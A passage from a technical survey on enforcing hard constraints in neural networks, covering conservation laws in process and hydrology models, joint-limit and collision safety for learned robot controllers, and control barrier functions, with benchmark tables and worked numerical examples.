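Lastrucci and Schweidtmann compared ENFORCE with KKT-Hardnet, a method from *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Iftakher, Golder and colleagues, 2025). KKT-Hardnet searches for the true nearest point by solving all the conditions that such a point must meet, which takes more computation per step than ENFORCE. One test was a distillation process that separates a refrigerant mixture. The other was a plant that blends three feeds into two products, with equations for the flows and sulfur, and upper limits on the sulfur in each product.

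| Method | Distillation: squared error | Largest broken equation | Run time | Blending: squared error | Largest broken equation | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.000000076 | 0.003 | 0.1 ms | 64 | 7.4 | 0.2 ms |
| ENFORCE | 0.00000012 | under 10⁻⁷ | 6 ms | 61 | under 10⁻⁷ | 57 ms |
| KKT-Hardnet, faster version | 0.0000020 | under 10⁻⁷ | 5 ms | 48 | 0.003 | 180 ms |
| KKT-Hardnet, original | 0.00011 | under 10⁻⁷ | 290 ms | 54 | under 10⁻⁷ | 660 ms |

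In the distillation test, the plain network was the most accurate of the four, and obeying the equations raised ENFORCE's squared error by more than half. In the blending test, the constrained networks were somewhat more accurate, but the faster KKT-Hardnet's results varied widely between runs.

Lastrucci and Schweidtmann also trained ENFORCE to replace an optimization solver on problems with 200 variables and 150 nonlinear equations. Its objective value was within 6% of the solver's, and it took 0.14 seconds on a graphics processor, while the solver took 3.4 seconds on ordinary processors. A plain network violated some equations by almost 500. On a version with linear equations, where both completion and projection apply, ENFORCE's objective value was within 0.5% of the solver's, while DC3's was about 41% worse than the solver's. DC3 was four times as fast as ENFORCE. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann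 attribute ENFORCE's better objective value to the stability of projection.

The acceptable size of a violation depends on how the predictions are used. An error of 0.001 liters per minute, always in the same direction, hardly matters in a single prediction of the tank's contents. But if a network predicts the contents minute by minute, starting each prediction from the last, the error adds up to about 1.4 liters in a day.

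### Balanced but wrong

Suppose the tank's true outflows are 5, 3 and 2 liters per minute, and a network predicts 4, 4.5 and 1.5. The predictions add up to the correct total of 10 because the errors of −1, +1.5 and −0.5 cancel, but every flow is wrong, one of them by half. Beucler and colleagues express this as an identity in which the squared violation of a balance equals the sum of the squared errors plus the products of different errors. In the example, the squares add up to 3.5 and the products to −3.5. Enforcing a conservation law makes the combined total zero, but the individual errors can still be large.

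A linear conservation law rules out only one of the directions in which a prediction can be wrong, so the accuracy it adds depends on the number of outputs. If the three flows have independent errors of equal size, projection removes a third of the squared error on average. The climate network of Beucler and colleagues has four laws for more than 200 outputs, so by the same reasoning the reduction should be about 2%. In their tests, however, the constrained network's error was up to 3% larger than the plain network's. The constrained network predicted the combined heating term in the energy balance better, but not the individual parts of that term. Obeying the laws also did not guarantee good predictions far outside the training data, such as in the tropics of a warmer climate.

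Chen and colleagues found a larger benefit. For a simulated chemical plant with five predicted flows and a single mass balance, KKT-hPINN's typical error was 26% below the plain network's. Projecting the plain network's outputs after training lowered the error by only 2%, so nearly all of the gain came from training with the layer in place. Even the two flows that don't appear in the balance became more accurate. Training with a penalty gave the worst result, with four times the plain network's error. In a distillation test with about 5,000 samples, the advantage almost disappeared when the networks trained on most of the data and returned when they trained on less. Pulsipher also found the clearest improvement with small training sets. A conservation law supplies information that the network could otherwise learn from examples, so it helps most when examples are scarce.

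All of this assumes that the measured data obey the law. If a faulty meter reads an inflow of 10 liters when the true inflow is 9.5, a network could still learn to predict the correct outflows, and projection would then add half a liter of water that does not exist. River forecasting has this problem because rainfall records are often biased. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) compares an ordinary network with one that conserves water by design, on 530 river basins in the United States. On a skill scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow, the median with one rainfall record was 0.77 for the ordinary network and 0.76 for the conserving one. With another record, both scored 0.74. A traditional hydrological model, which also conserves water, scored 0.65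 and 0.67, so the conservation law explains little of its disadvantage relative to the ordinary network.

In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds of network only on years without large floods, then tested them on years with large floods. The conserving network did worse than the ordinary one, even though the law might be expected to help most in floods larger than any in the training data, where examples give no direct guidance. Both networks still did better than the traditional models.

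### Predictions and commands

The real flows balance whatever the network predicts, so correcting a prediction only makes its numbers consistent with each other. If the three numbers are instead commands to pumps at the outlets and add up to 9.4, the tank gains 0.6 liters every minute and eventually overflows. Correcting the commands prevents this, as long as the pumps deliver what the commands specify. Commands of 4, 4.5 and 1.5 also keep the level constant, so they may be good commands even though they would be a poor prediction.

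In predictive control, a controller plans a series of commands together with the positions they should lead to, and replans at every step. Goertzen and colleagues trained a network with HardNet++ to produce such plans for a simulated wheeled robot that had to drive around an obstacle. Each ten-step plan contained 50 numbers, which gave the commands and the resulting positions and headings. The plan had to satisfy 30 equations of motion, plus 50 inequalities that limited the commands and kept the positions outside the obstacle. They compared the network's plans with a solver's for 100 starting positions.

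| Method | Average cost above the solver's | Largest error in the motion equations | Largest excess over a command limit | Largest violation of the obstacle limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet++ | 1.4% | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| DC3 | 13.6% | 0 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Network with penalty | 24.8% | 0.209 | 0.109 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ produced by far the best plans, but it broke all three kinds of constraint slightly, even after 500 correction steps. Most of the motion equations contain the position before and after a step, with slopes of −1 and 1, so if the equations enter the layer as written, L is at least 2. The theorem would then require a damping above 1 and would not cover this experiment, which used 0.3. Goertzen and colleagues report no run times, so it is unclear whether a robot could carry out 500 correction steps between two commands.

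The command limits are simple ranges, so a squashing function could enforce them exactly. The error in the motion equations is harder to deal with, because the commands would not take the robot to the planned positions. The obstacle limit applies to those positions, so a plan can clear the obstacle while its commands steer the robot into it. In the run that Goertzen and colleagues show, the robot avoided the obstacle. A designer can make the obstacle limit apply to the commands themselves by computing the positions from them step by step. This is completion in a case where the equations always have exactly one solution. The limit then covers the real robot to the extent that the equations describe it correctly.

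## Respecting joint limits when the robot cannot stop at once

A limit on a joint's position is harder to enforce than a limit on a command, which can take effect at once, because a moving joint needs some distance to stop. A command can therefore satisfy every limit at the next time step and still make a later violation certain.

### The last chance to brake

Suppose a joint at 0.80 radians (1 rad is about 57 degrees) is moving at 1 rad/s toward its limit at 1.00 rad, and its motor can slow it by at most 2 rad/s². Stopping from a speed v then takes a distance of v²/4, which is 0.25 rad here. Even if the motor brakes fully and immediately, the joint will stop at 1.05 rad, past its limit.

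Checking only the next position detects the problem too late. If the controller sends a command every 0.1 seconds, the next position is 0.90 rad at constant speed and 0.89 rad with full braking, both within the limit. With continued full braking, the joint reaches 0.96 rad after the second step. The check fails only at that point, because the lowest position the joint can reach in the third step is 1.01 rad. At a speed of 1 rad/s, the joint had to start braking by 0.75 rad to stay within the limit.

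The rule "the next position must be at most 1.00" lacks recursive feasibility, the property that every allowed action leaves at least one allowed action at the next step. A stricter rule, which requires the joint's position plus its stopping distance to be at most 1.00 after the action, has this property. Once a joint satisfies this rule, full braking will keep satisfying it, because the position rises by exactly as much as the stopping distance falls. The states that satisfy the rule form an invariant set, a concept the next section covers.

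The stricter rule restricts the joint much earlier. At 0.60 rad and 1 rad/s, accelerating at 2 rad/s² for one step would bring the joint to 0.71 rad at 1.2 rad/s, and it could not stop before 1.07 rad. In this state, the rule allows an acceleration of at most about 0.87 rad/s².

### OptLayer corrects one step at a time

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, first measured how well penalties work. They trained a simulated two-joint arm by trial and error to reach a target without touching an obstacle. The arm received a bonus near the target, and a collision ended the episode and subtracted 20, 100, 200 or 1,000 points.

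With the smallest penalty, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. Its best strategy was to rush to the target for the bonus and risk hitting the obstacle, because a collision only started a new episode. With the largest penalty, it collided less but stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 points led to similar rewards, but the arm collided half as often with 200. Even with a well-chosen penalty, the arm learns to avoid the obstacle only after many collisions, which may break a real robot.

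OptLayer instead replaces the network's action with the nearest one that satisfies all the limits, which is a projection. The action x lists how far each joint should turn during one time step of length T. The layer minimizes the squared distance between x and the network's output, subject to limits that are linear in x. Such a problem is called a quadratic program. Four kinds of limits fit into it:

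- Position: x can be at most the remaining distance to the joint's limit, 0.20 rad in the example.
- Speed: x can be at most T times the maximum speed.
- Torque, the turning force of a motor: for a given position and speed, torque depends linearly on acceleration, which is roughly x/T² − v/T, where v is the current speed. A torque limit is therefore also linear in x.
- Collisions: when part of the robot comes within a chosen distance of an obstacle, the program limits how fast the gap may shrink. The permitted speed falls in proportion to the gap and reaches zero at a safety margin.

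Pham and colleagues then trained networks to control a simulated UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. The program had 20 collision constraints and 36 joint constraints, an upper and a lower limit on each joint's position, speed and torque. They compared four training schemes over 7,000 episodes each.

| Actions the arm executed | Actions the network learned from | Episodes to an average reward of 700 | Training time to that point |
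|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Corrected | Raw | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Corrected | Corrected | never | never |
| Corrected | Both | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

The arm never collided under the three schemes that used correction. The network trained without correction learned to reach the target but not to avoid the obstacle.

Learning from corrected actions alone failed completely, even though the arm had carried out those actions. Pham and colleagues think it failed because the training method is designed for actions that the network itself would be likely to choose, and the corrected actions were at first too different from those. The last scheme avoids the problem by updating the network twice. The first update uses the raw actions, with the reward reduced according to how far they broke the limits, and the second uses the corrected actions with their full reward.

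On a real UR5 arm, the network trained without correction knocked over a balloon while reaching a target behind it, while the network trained with the last scheme reached the target and avoided the balloon. The second network also followed a target on a toy train, although it had not practiced this, and backed the arm away when someone moved the obstacle toward it. Another network learned from scratch on the real arm to reach a fixed target, with a cake as the obstacle, and the arm did not touch the cake in six hours of training.

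These trials support the layer's usefulness but do not show that its program always has a solution. Kiemel and Kröger (2021) object in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* that looking only at the current step is not enough for fast movements, because a violation may become unavoidable later. Suppose the example joint brakes as hard as it can and OptLayer runs every 0.01 seconds. At 0.998 rad, the joint is still moving at about 0.46 rad/s. The position limit then requires x to be at most 0.002, while the torque limit requires at least 0.0044, so no x satisfies both.

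The collision limit starts slowing the robot before contact, as the gap shrinks, but it can require more braking than the motors can deliver. If the permitted speed falls from 1 m/s to zero over the last 10 centimeters, a robot arriving at 1 m/s must decelerate at 10 m/s² from the start.

### Choosing from a safe range of accelerations

Kiemel and Kröger, who worked at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, don't correct the network's output afterward. They first compute which accelerations are safe for each joint and then let the network choose among them. The network outputs a number m between −1 and 1 for each joint, and the acceleration at the next decision step is:

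a = a_min + (1 + m)/2 × (a_max − a_min)

For the joint at 0.60 rad and 1 rad/s, safe accelerations range from −2 to about 0.87 rad/s². Every possible output gives an acceleration within this range: an output of 1 gives 0.87, 0 gives −0.56, and −1 gives full braking.

The real calculation is harder because Kiemel and Kröger also limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. High jerk wears out joints and makes a robot vibrate. With a jerk limit, a joint cannot brake at full strength immediately. If the example joint's deceleration can change by at most 20 rad/s³, it needs 0.1 seconds to build up to 2 rad/s² and another 0.1 seconds to ease off before stopping. This increases its stopping distance from 1 rad/s from 0.25 to 0.30 rad.

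Each type of limit gives its own highest safe acceleration, and the smallest of these becomes a_max. For the position limit, the highest safe acceleration is the one after which the hardest permitted braking brings the joint to rest exactly at the limit. If the controller could act at any moment, two equations would determine this acceleration, one for the final speed of zero and one for the final position. But the network makes decisions only at fixed times, so every change in the braking has to fall on one of those times. Kiemel and Kröger solve the problem in four stages:

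1. They compute when the joint would reach full deceleration, and round this up to the next decision step.
2. With that time fixed, they compute when the joint would reach its position limit, and round this up as well. Without this rounding, the joint would oscillate around the limit.
3. They compute when the deceleration has to start easing off, and again move this to a decision step.
4. With all three times fixed, they solve the two equations for the acceleration.

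Each stage has an exact formula, and the whole calculation took 0.11 milliseconds per joint per decision. Assuming continuous control causes errors when decisions are infrequent. An existing program that makes this assumption kept a joint within its limits at 300 decisions per second, but at 10 per second the joint exceeded both its position and speed limits.

### Measured against penalties

Kiemel and Kröger tested the method on a simulated KUKA iiwa, an industrial arm with seven joints. The arm had to move all its joints as fast as possible for five seconds, which works best if each joint swings between its two position limits. They compared their method with two penalties, both of which are soft constraints. The "hard" penalty set the reward to zero whenever a joint broke a position or speed limit. The "soft" penalty reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed 50% of a limit. Each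 row below summarizes 1,000 episodes with a fully trained network, and values are shares of the limit.

| Decisions per second | Method | Average speed | Episodes with a violation | Highest position | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Safe range | 0.91 | 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 240 | Soft penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 240 | Hard penalty | 0.71 | 52.7% | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 20 | Safe range | 0.88 | 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
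| 20 | Soft penalty | 0.44 | 1.2% | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| 20 | Hard penalty | 0.58 | 41.5% | 1.14 | 1.69 |

With penalties, the robot moved more slowly and often violated the limits. It moved more slowly because a penalty near the limits discourages the positions and speeds that the task rewards. Penalties would presumably do better on a task that keeps the joints well away from their limits. The safe range came close to the best possible average speed, which was 0.92 at both frequencies.

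Kiemel and Kröger also trained a network to make the arm roughly follow a movement while balancing a ball on a plate, and transferred it to a real KUKA iiwa. The network made 20 decisions per second. In simulation, a network running at this rate kept the ball in place in 99.4% of episodes, while one making 240 decisions per second succeeded in only 0.5%, so frequent decisions can make learning harder. The transfer worked without any special treatment of model errors. Kiemel and Kröger attribute this to the network choosing accelerations instead of torques. A separate controller computes the torques.

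This separation also limits what the guarantee covers, because it applies to the commanded movement, which the joint follows only approximately. *PolicyIK* (2026) trains networks to position robot arms precisely. A joint that holds a position near its limit against gravity needs a command slightly beyond the limit, so the controller lets the command exceed the limit by up to 2 degrees while the measured joint is still inside. Once the joint reaches the limit, the controller accepts no further outward step. This suits a joint that moves slowly into position, but the rule alone would not stop a fast joint in time.

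When the limits are known in advance, much of the calculation can happen before training. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Jerk-Bounded Trajectory Generator*, Alizadeh Kolagar, Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2024) compute the highest safe speed at many distances from each joint's limit and store the results in a table. Without a jerk limit, the entries for the example joint would be 1 rad/s at a distance of 0.25 rad, 0.89 rad/s at 0.20 rad and 0.63 rad/s at 0.10 rad. The network then chooses a speed within the range allowed by this table and the other limits. They tested the method only on a simulated heavy-duty loading arm.

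### A braking movement in reserve

Each joint can have its own safe range because its position limit does not depend on the other joints. Collisions and torques do depend on the other joints, and no simple formula gives a safe range for them.

*Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2022) solves this problem with a stored fallback. The network chooses a movement for the next 0.1 seconds from the safe range. The controller adds a braking movement that brings the whole robot to rest, and a physics simulator checks the combination for collisions and excessive torques. If the check finds no violation, the robot carries out the network's movement and the controller stores the braking movement. Otherwise, the robot begins the braking movement stored at the previous step.

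This fallback always exists if the robot starts at rest in a safe position. The robot carries out a new movement only if a simulation has shown that it can stop safely afterward, and once it has stopped, it can stay where it is. The method is therefore recursively feasible, although it can be stricter than necessary. In the earlier example, a command to accelerate at 2 rad/s² from 0.60 rad would fail the check and trigger full braking, even though an acceleration of 0.87 rad/s² would have been safe.

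The largest comparison used ARMAR-6, a humanoid robot whose two arms can hit each other. Each arm had to reach as many targets as possible in eight seconds.

| Training | Use | Targets reached | Episodes with collisions | Steps replaced by braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fallback | Without fallback | 18.6 | 64.8% | – |
| Without fallback | With fallback | 14.9 | 0% | 23.0% |
| With fallback | With fallback | 16.1 | 0% | 9.1% |

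Adding the fallback to a finished network prevented all collisions, but the robot reached a fifth fewer targets. Training with the fallback made up part of this shortfall because the network learned to avoid movements that would trigger braking. When Kiemel and Kröger also computed the reward from the commanded positions instead of the delayed real ones, the robot reached 17.6 targets.

The fallback also worked for torque limits. When the limits of a simulated industrial arm were lowered by 40%, a network trained only to avoid collisions exceeded them in 52.3% of episodes. With the torque check, it never exceeded them, but the number of targets it reached fell from 8.9 to 8.2.

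Kiemel and Kröger set a safety margin of 1 centimeter for collisions. No collisions occurred, but the closest distance in some tests was only about 0.2 centimeters, partly because the simulator checked distances only 100 times per second and partly because the robot did not follow its commands exactly. A larger margin can compensate for both. Computing time also limited the method, which ran in real time with the collision check for one or two arms, but not for a four-armed version of ARMAR-6 with 33 joints.

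An experiment on a real KUKA iiwa tested what happens when the surroundings change after training. A computer monitor in front of the arm was rotated so that it blocked the way to a target. The network had not been trained on the new orientation, but the simulator had the updated shape, and the arm braked before hitting the monitor, though it could no longer reach the target. The guarantee depends on the simulator having the correct position and shape of every obstacle, and on the obstacles standing still.

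### When standing still is not safe

A moving obstacle can still hit a robot that has stopped. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) measured how much this weakens the braking fallback. They also trained a second network to move the robot out of the way, as an alternative fallback. Before each step, the simulator checked whether this network could avoid a collision for the next two seconds. The table gives the average time until a collision when a simulated arm made random movements.

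| Moving obstacles | No fallback | Braking | Evasive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects on fixed orbits | 2.6 s | 13.9 s | over 2,000 s |
| Balls thrown at the robot | 3.3 s | 21.3 s | 160 s |
| A person's moving arms | 3.4 s | 31.9 s | 72 s |

Every remaining collision with the braking fallback involved a moving obstacle. The evasive network did much better, but it has a hard guarantee only if the simulation matches reality and the simulator finds each new collision-free escape before the previous one ends. Neither condition holds for a person who may reach in any direction. When Kiemel and colleagues made the person's movements predictable, the average time to a collision rose from 72 seconds to over 2,000.

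The two-second simulations also took longer to run than the movements themselves, so a real robot would need a faster computer or a quicker method. Kiemel and colleagues trained another network to estimate the risk of a collision without running the simulation. This network runs in real time but makes its own errors.

They also compared their approach with OptLayer's quadratic program, which they say does not ensure recursive feasibility. In a simplified version of the orbit test, a robot controlled by an untrained network collided after an average of 36 seconds when using the quadratic program and 855 seconds when using the evasive fallback. After training, the times were 2,217 and 4,325 seconds, and the robot with the evasive fallback also reached more targets. Training narrowed the relative gap because a network can learn to avoid states where the program has no solution, but nothing guarantees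 that it will.

Braking can also be a poor choice even when it is safe. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that fallbacks that stop the robot tend to reduce its performance. Its fallback instead moves an arm toward the middle of a region that is probably free of collisions.

### Following a path

A robot that welds a seam or carries a tray has to follow a path, not just reach a target. Standard methods compute the fastest way to do this in advance, so they need to know the whole path and cannot react to sensor readings. In *Learning Time-optimized Path Tracking with or without Sensory Feedback*, Kiemel and Kröger (2022) trained networks that receive only the next part of the path and choose accelerations from the safe range.

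The range guarantees that the commanded movement obeys the limits on each joint's position, speed, acceleration and jerk. The controller is rewarded for moving fast, staying close to the path and, in some tasks, balancing a ball on a plate or keeping a humanoid robot upright, but the range doesn't guarantee any of these.

The rewarded conditions held only approximately. On random paths, the hand of a simulated KUKA iiwa was 3.3 centimeters off the path on average, and its largest deviation was typically 7.5 centimeters. A path that passes 5 centimeters from a wall could therefore lead to a collision even if every joint obeys its limits. The standard method TOPP-RA followed the same paths almost perfectly and took 78% as long, but it had the whole path in advance and did not limit jerk.

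When the reward did not include the ball's position, the ball fell off the plate in every episode. When it did, the ball fell in 0.3% of episodes on simulated paths similar to the training paths, but the arm moved more slowly and strayed farther from the path. Kiemel and Kröger repeated the ball task on a real KUKA iiwa, using a touch-sensitive plate to measure the ball's position. The simulated humanoid ARMAR-4 fell over in 26% of episodes without a reward for balance and in 5% with one. It fell in 0.8% when the network could also move the legs.

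### A hardware trial from 2026

A more recent method keeps OptLayer's quadratic program but makes its position limit look ahead. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, built a safety filter that limits a joint's acceleration according to its speed v toward the limit and its remaining distance d. In its simplest form, the rule is:

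acceleration ≤ −λv + (λ²/4)d

The designer chooses λ, which sets how late the joint may brake. With λ = 10, the example joint has to start slowing at 0.60 rad, 0.40 rad before its limit. The rule then requires a deceleration of at most about 1.8 rad/s², which the motor can deliver. But if the joint moves at 1.2 rad/s, the same λ would require up to 2.2 rad/s², more than the motor can deliver. The rule is an example of a control barrier function, which the next section explains.

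Muraccioli and colleagues first tested the filter on a Kinova Gen3, a real arm with seven joints, using a publicly available network trained without safety constraints. They started the arm from a different position than in training. The filter kept every joint within its limits, whereas without it a joint exceeded its limit and the arm's own protection shut the arm down. In ordinary use, where the arm did not approach any limit, the filter did not measurably change its movement.

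The other robot was a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints. Its walking network was trained with a method that sometimes ends an episode when the robot breaks a limit, which is another soft constraint. Each run lasted about a minute. The table shows violations per second on the real robot for the network alone and for two versions of the filter, one that stays close to the network's output torques and one that stays close to the accelerations those torques would produce.

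| Limit | Network alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The total fell by 92% with the better version, but nearly all of the drop came from torques. Without the filter, the network broke a position limit only about once in its minute of walking, so the humanoid trial gives little evidence about position limits, and the Kinova test is more informative. One version of the filter did worse than no filter on joint speed, a limit the network had not trained on.

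Neither version broke any limits in simulation, where the filter's equations matched the robot almost exactly. The real H1's weight differed from its official model by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of the total, and Muraccioli and colleagues could only partly correct for this. Their theorem allows for such errors, but then it guarantees only that the joint speeds won't exceed their limits by much.

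Obeying the limits also did not keep the robot from falling. In a simulated test at high walking speed, the robot always broke a joint limit or hit itself when the network ran alone, typically after 2.6 seconds. With the filter, it broke no limits but fell in every run, after about 3 seconds.

The filter is not recursively feasible either. Each limit has its own rule for braking early, but the robot must satisfy all the rules at once, and they can conflict. This happened on simulated uneven ground, with infeasibility rates of about 5% for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version. Until the program had a solution again, the controller either damped the joints' movement or passed on the network's own torques, clipped to the motors' limits. The theorem covers neither fallback.

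## Keeping a whole path inside a safe set

The stricter braking rule in the previous section restricts only a joint's next action, but it keeps the joint within its limit forever. A control barrier function extends this idea to other machines and to limits of almost any shape. It requires a set of states the machine can stay in, and finding such a set is often the hardest part.

### Invariant sets

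A machine may be touching nothing but already unable to avoid a collision, just as the joint at 0.80 radians was within its limit but could no longer stop in time. An invariant set contains no such states, because from every state in it, at least one available action keeps the machine in the set. If all of its states are also free of collision, a controller that always picks such an action never causes a collision. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) define safety as requiring every path that starts in the safe set to stay in it.

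A machine usually has many invariant sets. One consists of all the states in which the joint is at rest within its limits, since a resting joint can stay where it is, but a controller confined to this set could never move the joint. The largest invariant set leaves the controller the most freedom. For the joint, it contains every state from which full braking stops the joint before it passes a limit.

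### From all future time to the present action

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller must keep h from falling too fast:

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive rate that the designer chooses. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the boundary but not at all on it. It implies that h·e^(αt) never decreases, because the rate of change of that product is (ḣ + αh)·e^(αt). At time t, h is therefore at least h(0)·e^(−αt). This bound shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, so a machine that starts inside the set and always obeys the condition stays inside.

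Many machines follow equations of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, u the action, f the motion without any action and g the effect of the action. By the chain rule, ḣ is then ∇h·f + (∇h·g)u, where ∇h lists the slopes of h. The condition becomes:

(∇h·g)u ≥ −∇h·f − αh

Because u is the only unknown term, this is a linear constraint on the current action, even if the obstacle is round and the motion nonlinear. A constraint layer for linear constraints can enforce it. The usual alternative is a safety filter that solves a quadratic program like OptLayer's at every step, with one such constraint for each obstacle.

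For example, a cart is 0.2 m from a wall, and the command u is its speed toward the wall. Let h be the distance, so that ḣ = −u, and let the rate be 2 per second. The condition is −u ≥ −2 × 0.2, so the speed must not exceed 0.4 m/s. At 0.1 m the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at 0.05 m it is 0.1 m/s. If the network keeps outputting 1 m/s, the filter slows the cart so that the distance halves about every 0.35 seconds. The cart is 2.7 cm from the wall after one second and never touches it.

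The condition is stricter than necessary. The cart could move at 1 m/s for 0.1 seconds and still be able to stop, 0.1 m from the wall. A higher rate allows more speed, but the derivation assumes that the command changes continuously. If the cart holds each command for 0.6 seconds, it travels 0.24 m at 0.4 m/s and hits the wall. At a rate of 2 per second, it can safely hold a command for at most 0.5 seconds.

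The cart must also be able to take an action that meets the condition. If the wall is moving toward the cart at 0.5 m/s, the condition requires the cart to back away at 0.1 m/s or more. A cart without a reverse gear cannot do this, so h is not a valid control barrier function for it.

### When the command is an acceleration

If the command is an acceleration a, the distance changes at the rate −v, where v is the current speed. This rate doesn't include a, so the condition on h doesn't limit a. A constraint's relative degree is the number of times it must be differentiated before the command appears. A limit on position has relative degree 1 for a robot that takes velocity commands and 2 for one that takes acceleration commands (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024, *POLICEd RL*).

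The remedy is to turn the condition on h into a second barrier function, h₂ = ḣ + κh, where κ is another positive rate. For the cart, h₂ is κd − v, where d is the distance. As long as h₂ is not negative, h obeys its own condition and the cart stays clear of the wall. The rate of change of h₂ does contain the command, and the condition on h₂ works out to:

a ≤ ακd − (α + κ)v

Suppose both rates are 2 per second and the cart moves at 0.3 m/s, again 0.2 m from the wall. Then a can be at most 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the cart has to brake at 0.4 m/s² or more. The filter that Muraccioli and colleagues tested on a humanoid uses the same rule, with both rates equal to λ/2. The rule keeps the cart safe only if h₂ is not negative at the start, which here means a speed of at most 0.4 m/s, and only if the brakes can deliver the required braking.

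*PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) applies the extra derivative to a simulated two-link arm. The network outputs an angular acceleration for each link, u₁ and u₂, and the angle between the links must stay within a range. The second derivative of this angle is u₂ − u₁. If the angle is 0.2 rad from its upper limit and approaches it at 0.3 rad/s, the numbers are the same as for the cart, so u₂ − u₁ can be at most −0.4. If the network outputs (0, 0.6), the formula for one linear limit changes this to (0.5, 0.1), which raises the first link's acceleration and lowers the second's.

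### Several limits at once

The tip of the arm also has to avoid a round obstacle, and a quadratic program that enforces every limit at once may have no solution. PoSafeNet instead applies the formula for each limit in turn, with the most important limit last. The last correction always holds, but it can undo an earlier one. Wong and colleagues put the limits on the angle last, so the tip may enter the forbidden region if that is the only way to keep the joint within its limits.

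Some limits have no natural order, such as those for three equally important obstacles. Correcting for one limit does not undo the correction for another if their rows, as defined in the section on linear limits, have a dot product of zero or more. The two limits on the raw output (3, 5) have rows (−1, 1) and (1, 0), whose dot product is −1, so correcting for them in turn never quite finished.

In 100 simulated runs of the arm with noisy commands, PoSafeNet never broke the angle limits or let the tip enter the obstacle. A plain network, trained on demonstrations that avoided the obstacle but ignored the angle limits, did both. A quadratic-program layer that could relax its limits with a penalty kept the angle in range but let the tip enter the obstacle.

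Wong and colleagues also steered a simulated vehicle among three obstacles. Three layers based on quadratic programs that could not relax the limits had a solution at every step in only 35% to 78% of runs. With PoSafeNet, the vehicle received a command at every step and never entered an obstacle. They designed both tasks to meet the condition on the rows. The condition may fail in a third task, driving from camera images, and they describe the safety in that task as empirical.

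### A vehicle among obstacles

Min and Azizan tested whether a network performs better when trained with the barrier condition in place. Their simulated vehicle had to approach a target past two elliptical obstacles. Its commands were a forward and a turning acceleration, so the barrier condition for each obstacle needed the extra derivative. They started from a standard controller designed without the obstacles in mind. The usual filter corrected this controller's actions one at a time, while the networks learned what to add to those actions to lower the cost of the whole path. The cost combined distance from the target with control effort.

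| Method | Cost | Largest violation | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller with filter | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
| HardNet-Aff | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 | 15.7 ms |
| Network with penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms |
| Unconstrained network | 422 | 158 | 0.2 ms |

HardNet-Aff's cost was 45% lower than the filter's, and neither method violated the barrier condition. The unconstrained network had an even lower cost but violated the condition heavily. The barrier condition is stricter than avoiding obstacles. In the run that Min and Azizan show, DC3 and the network with a penalty both appear to avoid the obstacles, and HardNet-Aff's cost was about 8% higher than theirs.

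The filter had to stay close to a controller that ignored the obstacles and headed for the target, which partly explains its high cost. Min and Azizan did not test a filter on a trained network, so the result shows the value of training with the constraint but not how much a filter would raise a better controller's cost.

HardNet-Aff's guarantee also requires the two obstacles' limits to be independent. If the obstacles were circles, this requirement would fail wherever the vehicle's reference point lay on the line through both centers, including in the gap between them. Near that line, the corrections could become very large.

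### Where safe sets come from

For the cart and the joint, a designer can write down the safe set by hand. For other machines, a computer can find it by elimination. It starts with all collision-free states and repeatedly deletes those from which no action leads to a remaining state, until nothing changes. For the joint, with commands every 0.1 seconds and full braking of 2 rad/s², the highest position that remains at a speed of 1 rad/s is 0.91 rad after the first round. It then falls to 0.84, 0.79, 0.76 and finally 0.75 rad, which is the braking point from the previous section.

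Reachability analysis computes which states a machine can reach or avoid. One common form, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, computes a value for each state that shows how close the machine would come to breaking its constraints, even with the best possible actions. The standard method computes these values on a grid of states whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, a single joint, which has a position and a speed, needs 10,000 grid points. A two-link arm needs 100 million, and an arm with six joints needs 10^24, which no computer can store. Kushwaha and Biron call high-dimensional and partly observed machines the main obstacle to scaling for all the methods they review.

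A neural network can learn the values without a grid, but if it rates a state as safe when failure from there is unavoidable, a filter that relies on it will let the machine enter that state. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) therefore distinguishes learned sets that a verifier has proved invariant from those that nobody has checked.

### A buffer that pushes back

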